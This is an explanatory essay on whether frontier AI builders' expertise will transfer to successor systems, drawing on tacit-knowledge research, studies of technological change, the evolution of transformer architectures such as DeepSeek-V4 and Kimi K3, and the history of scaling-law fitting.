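# Whether today's frontier builders' knowledge will carry over to successor AI systems

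## What frontier builders know and what would count as a successor

Frontier builders are the researchers and engineers who train the most capable AI models, most of them at large laboratories. They have spent years on one family of systems, transformers trained on enormous amounts of text. The transformer is a neural network design from 2017. A successor system is a future AI system that differs from today's models in its training, its structure or its designer. Knowledge carries over to a successor if it remains true and useful there. How much of the builders' knowledge would carry over is an open question, and builders disagree about it. The answer also matters outside the laboratories, because governments, investors and the public get much of what they believe about future AI from the people who built today's models.

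### How builders make a current model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the search for good values for them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this process in unusual detail for six open models. The largest has about 379 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23.6 billion for any one token, and a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens.

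In pretraining, the first stage, builders have the model predict the next token in web pages, program code, mathematics and scientific literature. The error on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is about 0.69 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training software calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and an algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. The K2 Team did this with 15.1 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the run took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. People in the field call the number of operations "computation" or "compute", and pretraining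 uses most of the compute in training.

The K2 Team then continued training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, for instance by using a search engine or running programs, a checker scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team trained five copies of the model this way, each for a different kind of work, and merged their weights into one model. They then fixed the remaining gaps by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. Other laboratories often fine-tune before reinforcement learning, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) the stages of development often overlap in practice. The weights stop changing at release, so conversations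 with users do not alter them, and a lasting improvement requires builders to train and release a new version.

Inside the network, each token becomes a list of numbers, 6,144 of them in the largest K2 model, and the list passes through 61 layers of similar design. Each layer first applies attention, which compares each position with the ones before it and gives it an average of their information, weighted by how well they match. A feed-forward network, a simpler block of arithmetic, then processes each position separately. The layer adds both results to the list. In most layers of this model, a router picks eight of 192 small feed-forward networks for each token, so most of the parameters are unused for any given token.

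### Five kinds of knowledge

Builders know several different sorts of thing about such a model.

- Component knowledge is knowing how a particular part works. One part, called RMSNorm, keeps the numbers in a list within a workable range by dividing them all by their root mean square. An older version also subtracted their average. Builders learned that they could leave the subtraction out and get about the same performance for less computation.
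- Scaling know-how is knowing how to predict and obtain gains from more computation, data and parameters. Nobody can afford to try ten learning rates on the largest run, so the K2 Team fitted a rule across models of different sizes and set the learning rate by the rule.
- Engineering know-how is knowing how to run, debug and pay for training on thousands of chips. A builder with this skill expects, for example, that long outputs will strain memory and expose faults in open-source software, a problem that the newsletter post Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes.
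- Behavioural knowledge is knowing what trained models tend to do, how they fail and how training changes this. The K2 Team found that small models fall into repetitive loops after a lot of training on long tasks, and cured this with a short extra stage that used the models' own looping outputs as examples of what to avoid.
- Forecasting judgement is skill at predicting what future systems will be able to do and when. A builder draws on it when she tells a parliamentary committee that models will do a month of software work unaided within two years.

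Human knowledge of the task itself, such as grammar or chess strategy, is a separate matter. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is mainly about this kind of knowledge. His thesis is that general methods with more computation overtake systems built on it.

### Knowledge that builders cannot write down

Much of what builders know exists in documents and code. The K2 Team released 17 code repositories, 380 checkpoints (saved copies of the models, most of them from partway through training) and the logs of 58 training runs, and a competent outsider can learn RMSNorm from its equation. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that its holders cannot fully write it down and others learn it mainly by working alongside them. In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance though she cannot explain how, and may even have an entirely wrong theory of it. Medical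 students can find the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they learn to recognize it by seeing patients. Polanyi accepted that analysis can make some of a skill explicit. A study might identify many of the cyclist's movements, but a learner would still have to discover how to combine them.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. In a conversation that he and Fetz later published, Collins recalled the result as very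 clean, because everyone whose laser worked had spent time with people who already had one. Rivalry explains part of this result, since some laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more.

The laboratories that taught the others did not fully understand the laser either. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape with templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. So people can be skilled with a system and still be wrong about which of its features matter, and they may never discover the mistake through daily practice as long as the system stays the same.

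Among AI builders, the most tacit knowledge is probably engineering know-how, forecasting judgement, and the part of behavioural knowledge that lets someone sense from a model's outputs that a run has gone wrong. Component knowledge and scaling know-how are easier to write down, although it takes practice to tell which small experiments to believe. There is little direct evidence on this. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how top researchers keep moving between the leading laboratories for extraordinary pay. This is consistent with the idea that researchers take their know-how with them, but a company might pay as much for someone's future ideas.

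In a 2010 book that Taber reviewed, Collins argued that a very significant form of tacit knowledge is located in society rather than in individuals. Collins and Thorne (2026) have since applied the point to language models. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), they hold that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement formed in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models cannot currently reach this. By contrast, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that models can uncover tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and help pass it on to novices. Both could be right, since laboratories record their decisions far more often than their corridor conversations. Whether models can acquire tacit knowledge becomes a pressing question if AI systems are to take over the builders'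 work.

### What happens to skill when a technology changes

Researchers studied how well expertise survives technical change in other industries long before the question arose for AI. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson proposed in 1986 that a major technical advance either enhances or destroys the competence of established firms. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, quote their definitions: an enhancing change builds "on existing know-how within a product class", while a destroying change requires new skills and knowledge both to develop and to produce the product. Tushman and Anderson expected newcomers to enter in large numbers after a destroying change and to stay out after an enhancing one. They tested this on airlines, cement and minicomputers, and the data supported them, according to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Technological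 discontinuities and organizational environments*. The airlines, however, had no competence-destroying change to examine.

How well a firm does after a technological change is an imperfect guide to whether its knowledge carried over. Rothaermel and Hill studied four industries over 26 years and found broad support for the view that established firms as a group can gain from a change that devalues their technical skills, if selling the new product requires specialized assets they already own. For example, EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost to GE Medical Systems, which had the reputation and service organization that hospitals wanted. Similarly, an AI laboratory that owns the data centres and has the customers could stay ahead through a shift that made much of its builders' knowledge worthless.

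*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) identified an easily overlooked kind of change, in which a product's parts stay the same but fit together differently. A maker of large ceiling fans who turns to portable fans still needs a blade, a motor and a control system. But the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, and its size, the weight of the housing and the airflow affect one another in new ways. The firm's knowledge of the parts is still useful, but it has to relearn how they interact. Because the parts look familiar, the firm may wrongly believe for years that it understands the new product.

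Their main case comes from the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against the wafer and shine light through it. The mechanism that separates mask and wafer in these machines matters only while the operator lines the two up. A proximity aligner also keeps a small gap between them during the exposure, to avoid damage, so the quality of the print depends on how precisely the mechanism holds that gap. Kasper treated its proximity aligner as a contact aligner with a slightly modified mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, the firm blamed errors in processing the wafers, which it believed had been the main source of trouble with the older machines. When Canon brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism, a team at Kasper examined it and called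 it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. Canon made 67 per cent of all proximity aligner sales up to 1986, and Kasper made 8 per cent.

Kasper had other troubles, including several changes of top management, and Henderson and Clark did their interviews years later, when everyone knew who had won. Still, the industry went through four changes of this type, and a new entrant took the lead each time. Forecasts failed in a similar way. Engineers at Perkin-Elmer, which later led the market, correctly predicted how the individual parts of their own machines and of a rival design would progress, but did not foresee how improvements in lenses and light-sensitive coatings would combine to favour the rival.

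Henderson and Clark also describe a car maker's engineers who had a reliable method for designing engine hoods, though nobody quite knew why it worked. In the 1970s they applied it to a thinner, stronger steel, and the hoods shook with the engine's vibration. Several things AI builders know resemble that method. A fitted learning-rate rule and the observation that small models start to loop both summarize how a network, its data and its training objective behave together. Either could fail in a new system even if builders recognized all of its parts.

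### Four routes to a successor

A new part alone does not make a model a successor. One of the K2 models uses a novel form of attention, but it is still a transformer, and its builders pretrained it on the same data and with the same recipe as the conventional K2 models. AI could move further from the present pattern by four main routes.

In the first route, reinforcement learning makes up far more of the training, so a model learns less from predicting text and more from the results of its own actions. The second is continual learning, in which a model retains what it learns from new experience after release without losing old skills. This would end the practice of releasing fixed weights. Researchers have told The Information that they hope to build such models, and some of them, including David Luan of Amazon, also doubt that broad pretraining should come before specialized training at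 all. The third route is a new architecture that replaces all or most of attention, for instance with layers that keep a fixed-size memory. In the fourth, AI systems themselves propose, code, run and interpret the experiments, and the result might even be an ordinary transformer whose design no human chose. The routes can be combined, and a successor could follow each one partly or fully.

Each route to a successor puts different knowledge at risk, so there is no single answer to whether builders' knowledge will carry over. Heavier reinforcement learning can leave the network's architecture unchanged, so knowledge of its components is likely to carry over. A learning-rate rule fitted to next-token prediction is less likely to, because the training data are now the model's own attempts and change as the model changes. Interconnects, drawing on experience of post-training, expected most lessons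 from an earlier project to apply directly to reasoning models, with infrastructure becoming more important. That is encouraging for engineering know-how but doesn't test forecasting judgement. A new architecture would make expertise in attention variants useless, while the skill of keeping thousands of chips running might carry over almost entirely. Under continual learning, knowledge of a model's behaviour is in doubt because the weights keep changing after builders test it. If AI systems design the successor, everything builders know about present models could remain true while they know little about why the new system is designed as it is.

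A builder may be the best available authority on how to train a successor but have no special authority on what it will do once trained or when it will arrive. Expertise in one of these areas gives outsiders little reason to defer to the builder on another.

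## What has stayed and what has changed in the transformer since 2017

Builders have replaced almost every part of the transformer since 2017 but kept its overall structure, so its history gives some evidence about which knowledge survives a change of design. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* as a system for machine translation. A six-layer encoder processed the source sentence, and a six-layer decoder generated the translation. Most later language models use only the decoder, and their layers still apply attention and then a feed-forward network.

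Nearly all the evidence comes from open models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading systems. In September 2026, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* had diagrams of 102 models. They included GPT-2 and gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released, but no Claude, Gemini or recent GPT. The strongest models may have changed either more or less than the open ones.

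### Attention and the cost of remembering

An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. A head turns each token's list into three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current token t with the key of every token i up to that point, and returns a weighted average of the values:

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

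The dot product qₜ·kᵢ is large when query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores in a similar range whatever the width of the head. The rest of the formula for aₜᵢ, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Builders write the operation for all tokens together as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

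Attention takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts. The model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a sequence of N tokens takes about N²/2 comparisons per head, and the software has to keep all the earlier keys and values in the KV cache. That hardly mattered for single sentences. But an AI agent that works for hours can fill a context of a million tokens, which requires storing 1,000,000 × (128 + 128) = 256 million numbers for one ordinary head with keys and values of width 128.

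Builders first shrank the cache of keys and values. In grouped-query attention, introduced in 2023, each head keeps its own queries but shares keys and values with other heads, so a layer might store only eight sets for all its heads. Latent attention came with DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. It projects the keys and values into a much smaller vector and caches only that vector (*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, 2026). With both methods, builders had to find out by experiment how far they could shrink the cache before the model got worse.

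*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a further step: shortening the sequence itself. The models alternate between two kinds of attention layer. Compressed sparse attention uses learned weights to merge the cache entries of every few tokens into one, and a small scoring network then selects which merged entries each query attends to. Heavily compressed attention merges far more tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries. With a context of a million tokens, the largest V4 model needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2, which was already efficient.

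Compression also keeps a query from using the tokens nearest to it, which usually matter most. A merged entry for the current block of text would contain tokens that come after the query, so the query may use only earlier blocks. DeepSeek's builders therefore added a window of recent, uncompressed tokens to every such layer. By September 2026 they had changed the design again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) drops heavily compressed attention and lets layers reuse one another's cache entries. It also splits the network into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each, and the decoder takes its long-range keys and values from the encoder's output. The model keeps 890 bytes of long-range cache per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. Detailed knowledge of heavily compressed attention thus lost much of its use for DeepSeek's newest model within a year.

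Some knowledge of how trained models behave also turned out to depend on the softmax. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere, and trained models tend to put it on the first token. Builders call this an attention sink, and some software for long texts relied on it by always keeping the first few tokens in memory. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a small gate that lets a head output nothing cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. DeepSeek V4 deals with the same problem by adding a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so that a head's weights can add up to less than one. A builder who expected sinks in every large language model would have been wrong about these newer ones.

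### The feed-forward block and normalization

The feed-forward block of 2017 widened each token's list of numbers fourfold, set the negative ones to zero and shrank the list again. Later builders replaced the zeroing step with smoother, gated functions. The larger change was the mixture of experts, a set of routed small networks like those in the largest K2-Horizon model. It allows a model to have far more parameters for the same computation per token.

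Builders had to learn how to keep the experts equally busy. Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, and because the experts sit on different chips, one overloaded expert delays the rest. An early remedy added a penalty for imbalance to the training error, but the penalty could interfere with learning. DeepSeek instead adjusts a small bias for each expert after every training step. This method needed a change to carry over to V4.1-Flash, which was trained on images and text together. DeepSeek gave each expert separate biases for image and text tokens, because the total load can be balanced even when image tokens are concentrated on certain experts.

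Normalization has changed in smaller ways. The 2017 design normalized the list after adding each block's output. Builders moved this step to the start of each block, which made deep networks easier to train, and later switched to a simpler calculation, RMSNorm. DeepSeek V4 also normalizes the queries and the compressed cache entries just before comparing them, which keeps the attention scores from growing too large. This let its builders leave out QK-Clip, which others had developed to control these scores during training.

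### Position encoding

The attention formula ignores the order of tokens. Shuffling the earlier tokens along with their keys and values would leave the weighted average unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values, different for each position, to each token's list of numbers before the first layer.

Most later models use rotary positions, introduced in 2021. The method treats pairs of numbers in a query or key as points on a plane and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, the rotations are mθ and nθ, and position affects the dot product only through (m − n)θ, which depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Builders who wanted longer contexts then had to learn how to rescale the angles, because training on short texts had not included the larger rotations.

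Rotary positions also needed adjusting when attention changed. In latent attention, rotating the keys would have prevented the software from working directly on the compressed lists, so DeepSeek put position in a small separate part of each key. In V4 each cache entry serves as both key and value, so rotating the key also rotates the value, and the head's output would carry the absolute positions of the tokens it came from. V4 corrects this by rotating the output back by the query's position, which leaves only relative distances. Builders understood rotary positions and shared cache entries separately, but had to work out how they interact. Henderson and Clark found similar relearning in firms whose products kept their parts but fitted them together differently.

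### The residual path

In the 2017 design each block adds its output to the list it received, so x becomes x + F(x). This running sum, the residual path, is among the most durable parts of the transformer. V4 widens it into several parallel lists, with a method called constrained hyper-connections. If X holds the lists before layer l, the update is

Xₗ₊₁ = Bₗ Xₗ + Cₗ F(Aₗ Xₗ)

A combines the lists into one input for the layer, B mixes the lists with one another, and C spreads the layer's output over the lists. With a single list and A, B and C all equal to 1, this is the old rule.

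An earlier version put no constraint on B, and DeepSeek's builders found that training often became numerically unstable when they stacked many layers. Compounding growth could explain this. If B enlarges the lists by 10 per cent in each of 60 layers, they grow by a factor of 1.1⁶⁰, about 300. V4 requires that B have no negative entries and that each row and each column add up to one. Such a matrix can only average the lists, so it cannot enlarge them overall. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so this remains true however many layers are stacked. The software produces each matrix by making every entry positive with an exponential and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

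DeepSeek's builders also took steps to keep their existing knowledge usable. They trained most of V4's parameters with a newer optimizer, Muon, instead of AdamW, and rescaled Muon's updates so that they could reuse the settings they had tuned for AdamW. For V4.1-Flash, they changed the architecture considerably but kept V4's post-training algorithm and focused on new data and tasks. Their knowledge of the post-training recipe therefore remained useful after a substantial change in attention, although the same people made both models and both still have attention in every layer.

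### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went further from the 2017 design with Kimi K3, released in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that accepts a million tokens of context. K3 is a hybrid model. Of its 93 layers, 24 use latent attention over the whole text, and the other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a memory of fixed size. Its predecessor, K2, used softmax attention in every layer.

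A KDA head stores a table S of 128 rows and 128 columns, and no separate entry for each token. To read from the table with a query q, the head computes Sᵀq. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, an explanation from an open-source project whose software runs models for users, sets out how each new token changes the table. The update has two steps:

S̃ = Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁

Sₜ = S̃ + βₜ kₜ (vₜ − S̃ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The model first fades the table's old contents by computing αₜ, a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, from the current token and multiplying each row of the table by one of them. It then computes S̃ᵀkₜ, the value the faded table holds under the new key. The head subtracts this from the new value vₜ, multiplies the difference by βₜ, which is also between 0 and 1, and writes the result into the table.

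If the faded table returns 2 for a key of length one and the new value is 5, the updated table will return 5 with β = 1 and 3.5 with β = 0.5. KDA is a form of linear attention, and earlier forms added each new value to the old contents, so they would return 7. If an email first puts a meeting on Tuesday and then moves it to Friday, addition leaves a blend of the two days, whereas KDA can replace Tuesday with Friday.

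The table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries however long the text is, compared with the 256 million numbers that an ordinary head stores at a million tokens. For a whole layer with K3's 96 heads, the figures at that length are:

| Kind of attention | Numbers stored per layer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 24.6 billion |
| Grouped-query attention with 8 sets of keys and values | 2.0 billion |
| Latent attention as in K3 | about 0.6 billion |
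| Kimi Delta Attention | 1.6 million |

KDA saves memory but loses exact recall. At most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another in 128 dimensions. With more than that, some keys overlap, and reading under one key returns part of what the head wrote under another. The layers with full attention can still look up any earlier token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, which draws on the released configuration, lists them as every fourth layer and the final one. By SGLang's calculation, a million-token request would take about 105 gigabytes on each chip if all 93 layers used latent attention. With 24 such layers, it takes about 27 gigabytes, plus a fixed 0.05 for all the KDA tables.

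K3 has no position encoding. Older entries in a KDA table have been faded and rewritten more than recent ones, so the table carries information about order, and the full-attention layers receive it from the KDA layers around them. K3 also has a new residual path. Its layers are grouped into eight blocks, and each layer takes as input a weighted mixture of the token's original list, the summed output of each earlier block and the running sum within its own block. The weights come from a softmax, so K3 applies the idea of attention to earlier layers as well as to earlier tokens. Raschka says in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this improves results slightly but consistently, for about 4 per cent more training cost. Moonshot reports roughly 25 per cent higher training efficiency. The two descriptions are compatible, because it can otherwise take a lot more computation to reduce error even slightly.

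People who run models for users had to relearn how to cache shared text. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, and providers save money by processing it once and reusing the result. This is simple with ordinary attention because each new token only adds entries to the cache. KDA overwrites its table at every token, so the first request to continue from a shared table would spoil it for the others. SGLang now keeps read-only snapshots of the tables and gives each request its own copy to change. Engineers still cache shared text for the same reason, but they had to work out a new method in the serving software, outside the attention layer itself.

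Moonshot reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning roughly that K2 would need 2.5 times as much computation to perform as well. The company credits the architecture together with better training and data recipes, so the figure does not show how much of the gain came from replacing attention.

Moonshot first tried the main idea on a smaller scale. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced KDA in October 2025 in a model with 48 billion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this model had full attention in 7 of its 27 layers, almost the same share as K3, which is 58 times larger. The median share among the seven 2026 hybrids it compares is also about a quarter. The layout carried over well, but Moonshot changed some details. For instance, K3 limits how much a table can fade in one step, which keeps the numbers in a range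 where the chips can use their fastest arithmetic.

Moonshot also soon replaced the full-attention layers. K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers but, as Raschka describes, uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in the other 24. In these layers, a scoring network selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query. GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections. Knowledge of a component can thus become useful at a second laboratory soon after the first publishes the component, even though no combination of components stays current for long.

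### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 it released MiniMax-Text-01, which used softmax attention in one of every eight layers and linear attention in the rest. That October, the month *Kimi Linear* appeared, it released M2 with full softmax attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in a public post.

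Sun's main reason was that the hybrid's weaknesses were hard to measure. The hybrid looked as good as full attention in MiniMax's small experiments and on the benchmarks the company used when developing Text-01, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that has to connect several pieces of information. The team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not tell whether the test would be reliable for a larger model or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Sun also said that the software for linear attention was immature. Providers still needed ways to store its memory at low precision, reuse the cache when prompts begin with the same text, and use speculative decoding, in which a quick draft model proposes tokens for the main model to check. Even so, he expected linear and sparse attention to become worthwhile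 as texts grew longer.

K3 addresses part of this. Its builders and SGLang's solved the problem of shared openings within nine months, and a hybrid now performs close to the best proprietary models. MiniMax and K3's builders also did not test quite the same thing, because MiniMax's linear layers used a simpler rule that did not correct old entries as KDA does. But Sun's point about measurement still applies to outside evidence such as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), which compares softmax attention with four linear designs. In its 350-million-parameter models, hybrids generally reached a lower error than purely linear networks but ran more slowly. MiniMax's small-scale results were encouraging too. A builder with years of experience with full attention would have had good reason to trust the benchmarks, but they did not reveal what the new layers did badly.

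### The Frankle and Rush wager

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush bet against him. The bet was still open in early December 2026.

Forecasters have leaned towards Frankle, but with very different degrees of confidence. In April 2026, the probability of his winning stood at 64 per cent on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the wager. In November 2025, nineteen forecasters had put the probability at 98 per cent on a nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). Both figures come from small groups, and neither reflects K3.

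Whether K3 counts as "Transformer-like" depends on the definition. One trader on Manifold reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts, and Rush apparently replied that they count as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids, but nobody there gave a ruling. Other markets have written definitions, which differ. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* accepts any model in which attention layers do most of the mixing between tokens, and it explicitly includes linear attention, so all 93 of K3's layers would count. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires multi-head self-attention at the core of the model, with some permitted modifications. K3's 24 latent attention layers would fit easily, but its 69 KDA layers are doubtful. A test that required some layer to attend to every earlier token would include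 K3 but exclude K3.1 Pro.

The people who build and describe these models tend to use the word "transformer" broadly. *DeepSeek-V4* says that its models retain the transformer architecture, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* calls K3 a mixture-of-experts transformer. This broad usage makes Frankle's side much easier to defend. A KDA layer passes a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, like the recurrent networks that the transformer displaced, so a definition that includes it would also include several designs proposed as replacements for attention.

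Frankle and Rush may also have to settle the bet without knowing the architectures of the models at the top of the benchmarks. Moonshot itself ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the companies that made those two models have not published their architectures.

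## Predicting large training runs from small ones

A laboratory can usually afford only one training run at its largest scale, so its builders have to choose the model's size, the amount of data and the optimizer's settings before they see the result. Scaling know-how lets them base these choices on cheaper experiments. They train many small models, fit a curve to the results, use the curve to plan the large run, and then compare the finished model with the forecast. If this procedure also works for a successor, builders could fairly quickly learn to train it, even if none of their present numbers applied.

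### Fitting a curve to small models

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that builders most often use for pretraining (reinforcement learning needs separate curves):

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's average error per token, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training. Builders find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to their small runs. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the original fitted values as E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

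To plan a run, builders also need to know how much computation it will take. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, or C = 6ND, where C is the computation for the whole run, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds the other four operations. The approximation leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. These take little computation on short texts, but in a standard transformer whose lists have 6,000 entries, they take as much as everything else combined once the text reaches about 72,000 tokens.

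For a fixed C, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) and minimizing the error gives aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ, so the best size grows in proportion to C raised to the power b/(a + b). When a and b are equal, this power is one half, and builders should increase size and data at the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated this exponent in three ways. They followed models of different sizes through training and noted which had the lowest error at each amount of computation. They also varied model size at nine fixed amounts of computation, and fitted the formula directly. These methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

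They then checked the forecast with a run about 190 times as large as the largest of the nine budgets. An existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For the same amount of computation, the curves recommended between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0. According to the formula, limited size adds 0.05 to Gopher's error and 0.09 to Chinchilla's, while limited data adds 0.22 to Gopher's and 0.14 to Chinchilla's, so Chinchilla's error is lower overall. This was only one check, because the team had no other comparable runs at that scale.

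### The correction of 2022

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had used a similar procedure but reached a different recommendation. In their fit, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. With 100 times the computation, their rule calls for a model about 29 times larger and 3.5 times the data, whereas the 2022 rule multiplies both by about 10. The earlier rule influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. By the 2022 estimate, a model as large as GPT-3 makes sense only if it trains on about 3.7 trillion tokens.

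Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had caused the difference. In the 2020 experiments the learning rate came down over the same long period in every run, so a short run ended while the rate was still high, and its error was worse than it needed to be. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They reproduced the 2020 result and then changed one thing after another, in over 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed like this:

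| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 experiments | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns each token's list of numbers into probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they counted computation, which understated the cost by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. They also gave every model the same warmup, a period at the start in which the learning rate rises. It was so long that small models appeared to need more data than they really did. The learning-rate decay made little difference. (The first exponent in the table is above 0.73 because the 2020 team had already adjusted its raw figure, 0.88, to allow for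 its large training batches.)

Pearce and Song assumed that the 2022 formula was correct and calculated the exponent someone would have measured with the small models of 2020 when leaving out the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. They got between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They attribute most of the discrepancy to leaving out the embeddings in small models, while Porian and colleagues also attribute part of it to the warmup and the tuning. Both groups reject the schedule as the main cause. The way of counting matters mostly for small models, because embeddings make up a large share of their parameters but a negligible share of a large model's.

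The exponent of 0.73 lasted about two years before builders corrected it with the same method that had produced it. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained small models and fitted curves, but their models were larger and their settings more suitable. A builder in 2021 could not have found the mistake by checking how well the curve fitted. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the fit that gave the wrong exponent had an R² of 0.999, where 1 would mean that every point lay on the line, and the fit that gave the corrected exponent had an R² of 0.997.

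Some of the constants from 2022 have not lasted either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the original confidence intervals. Its refit changed B from 411 to 2,085 and the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, which is outside the narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455 that Hoffmann and colleagues had given. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has also become less relevant, because it minimizes only the cost of training. A larger model also costs the provider more each time someone uses it, so a smaller model trained for longer may be cheaper overall. The K2 Team trained its largest model on about 640 tokens per active parameter, or 40 if all parameters are counted.

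Even the form of the equation is now in question. Because it adds the two terms, it implies that extra data lowers the error of a small model exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing size and data together helps more than this, and they raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ

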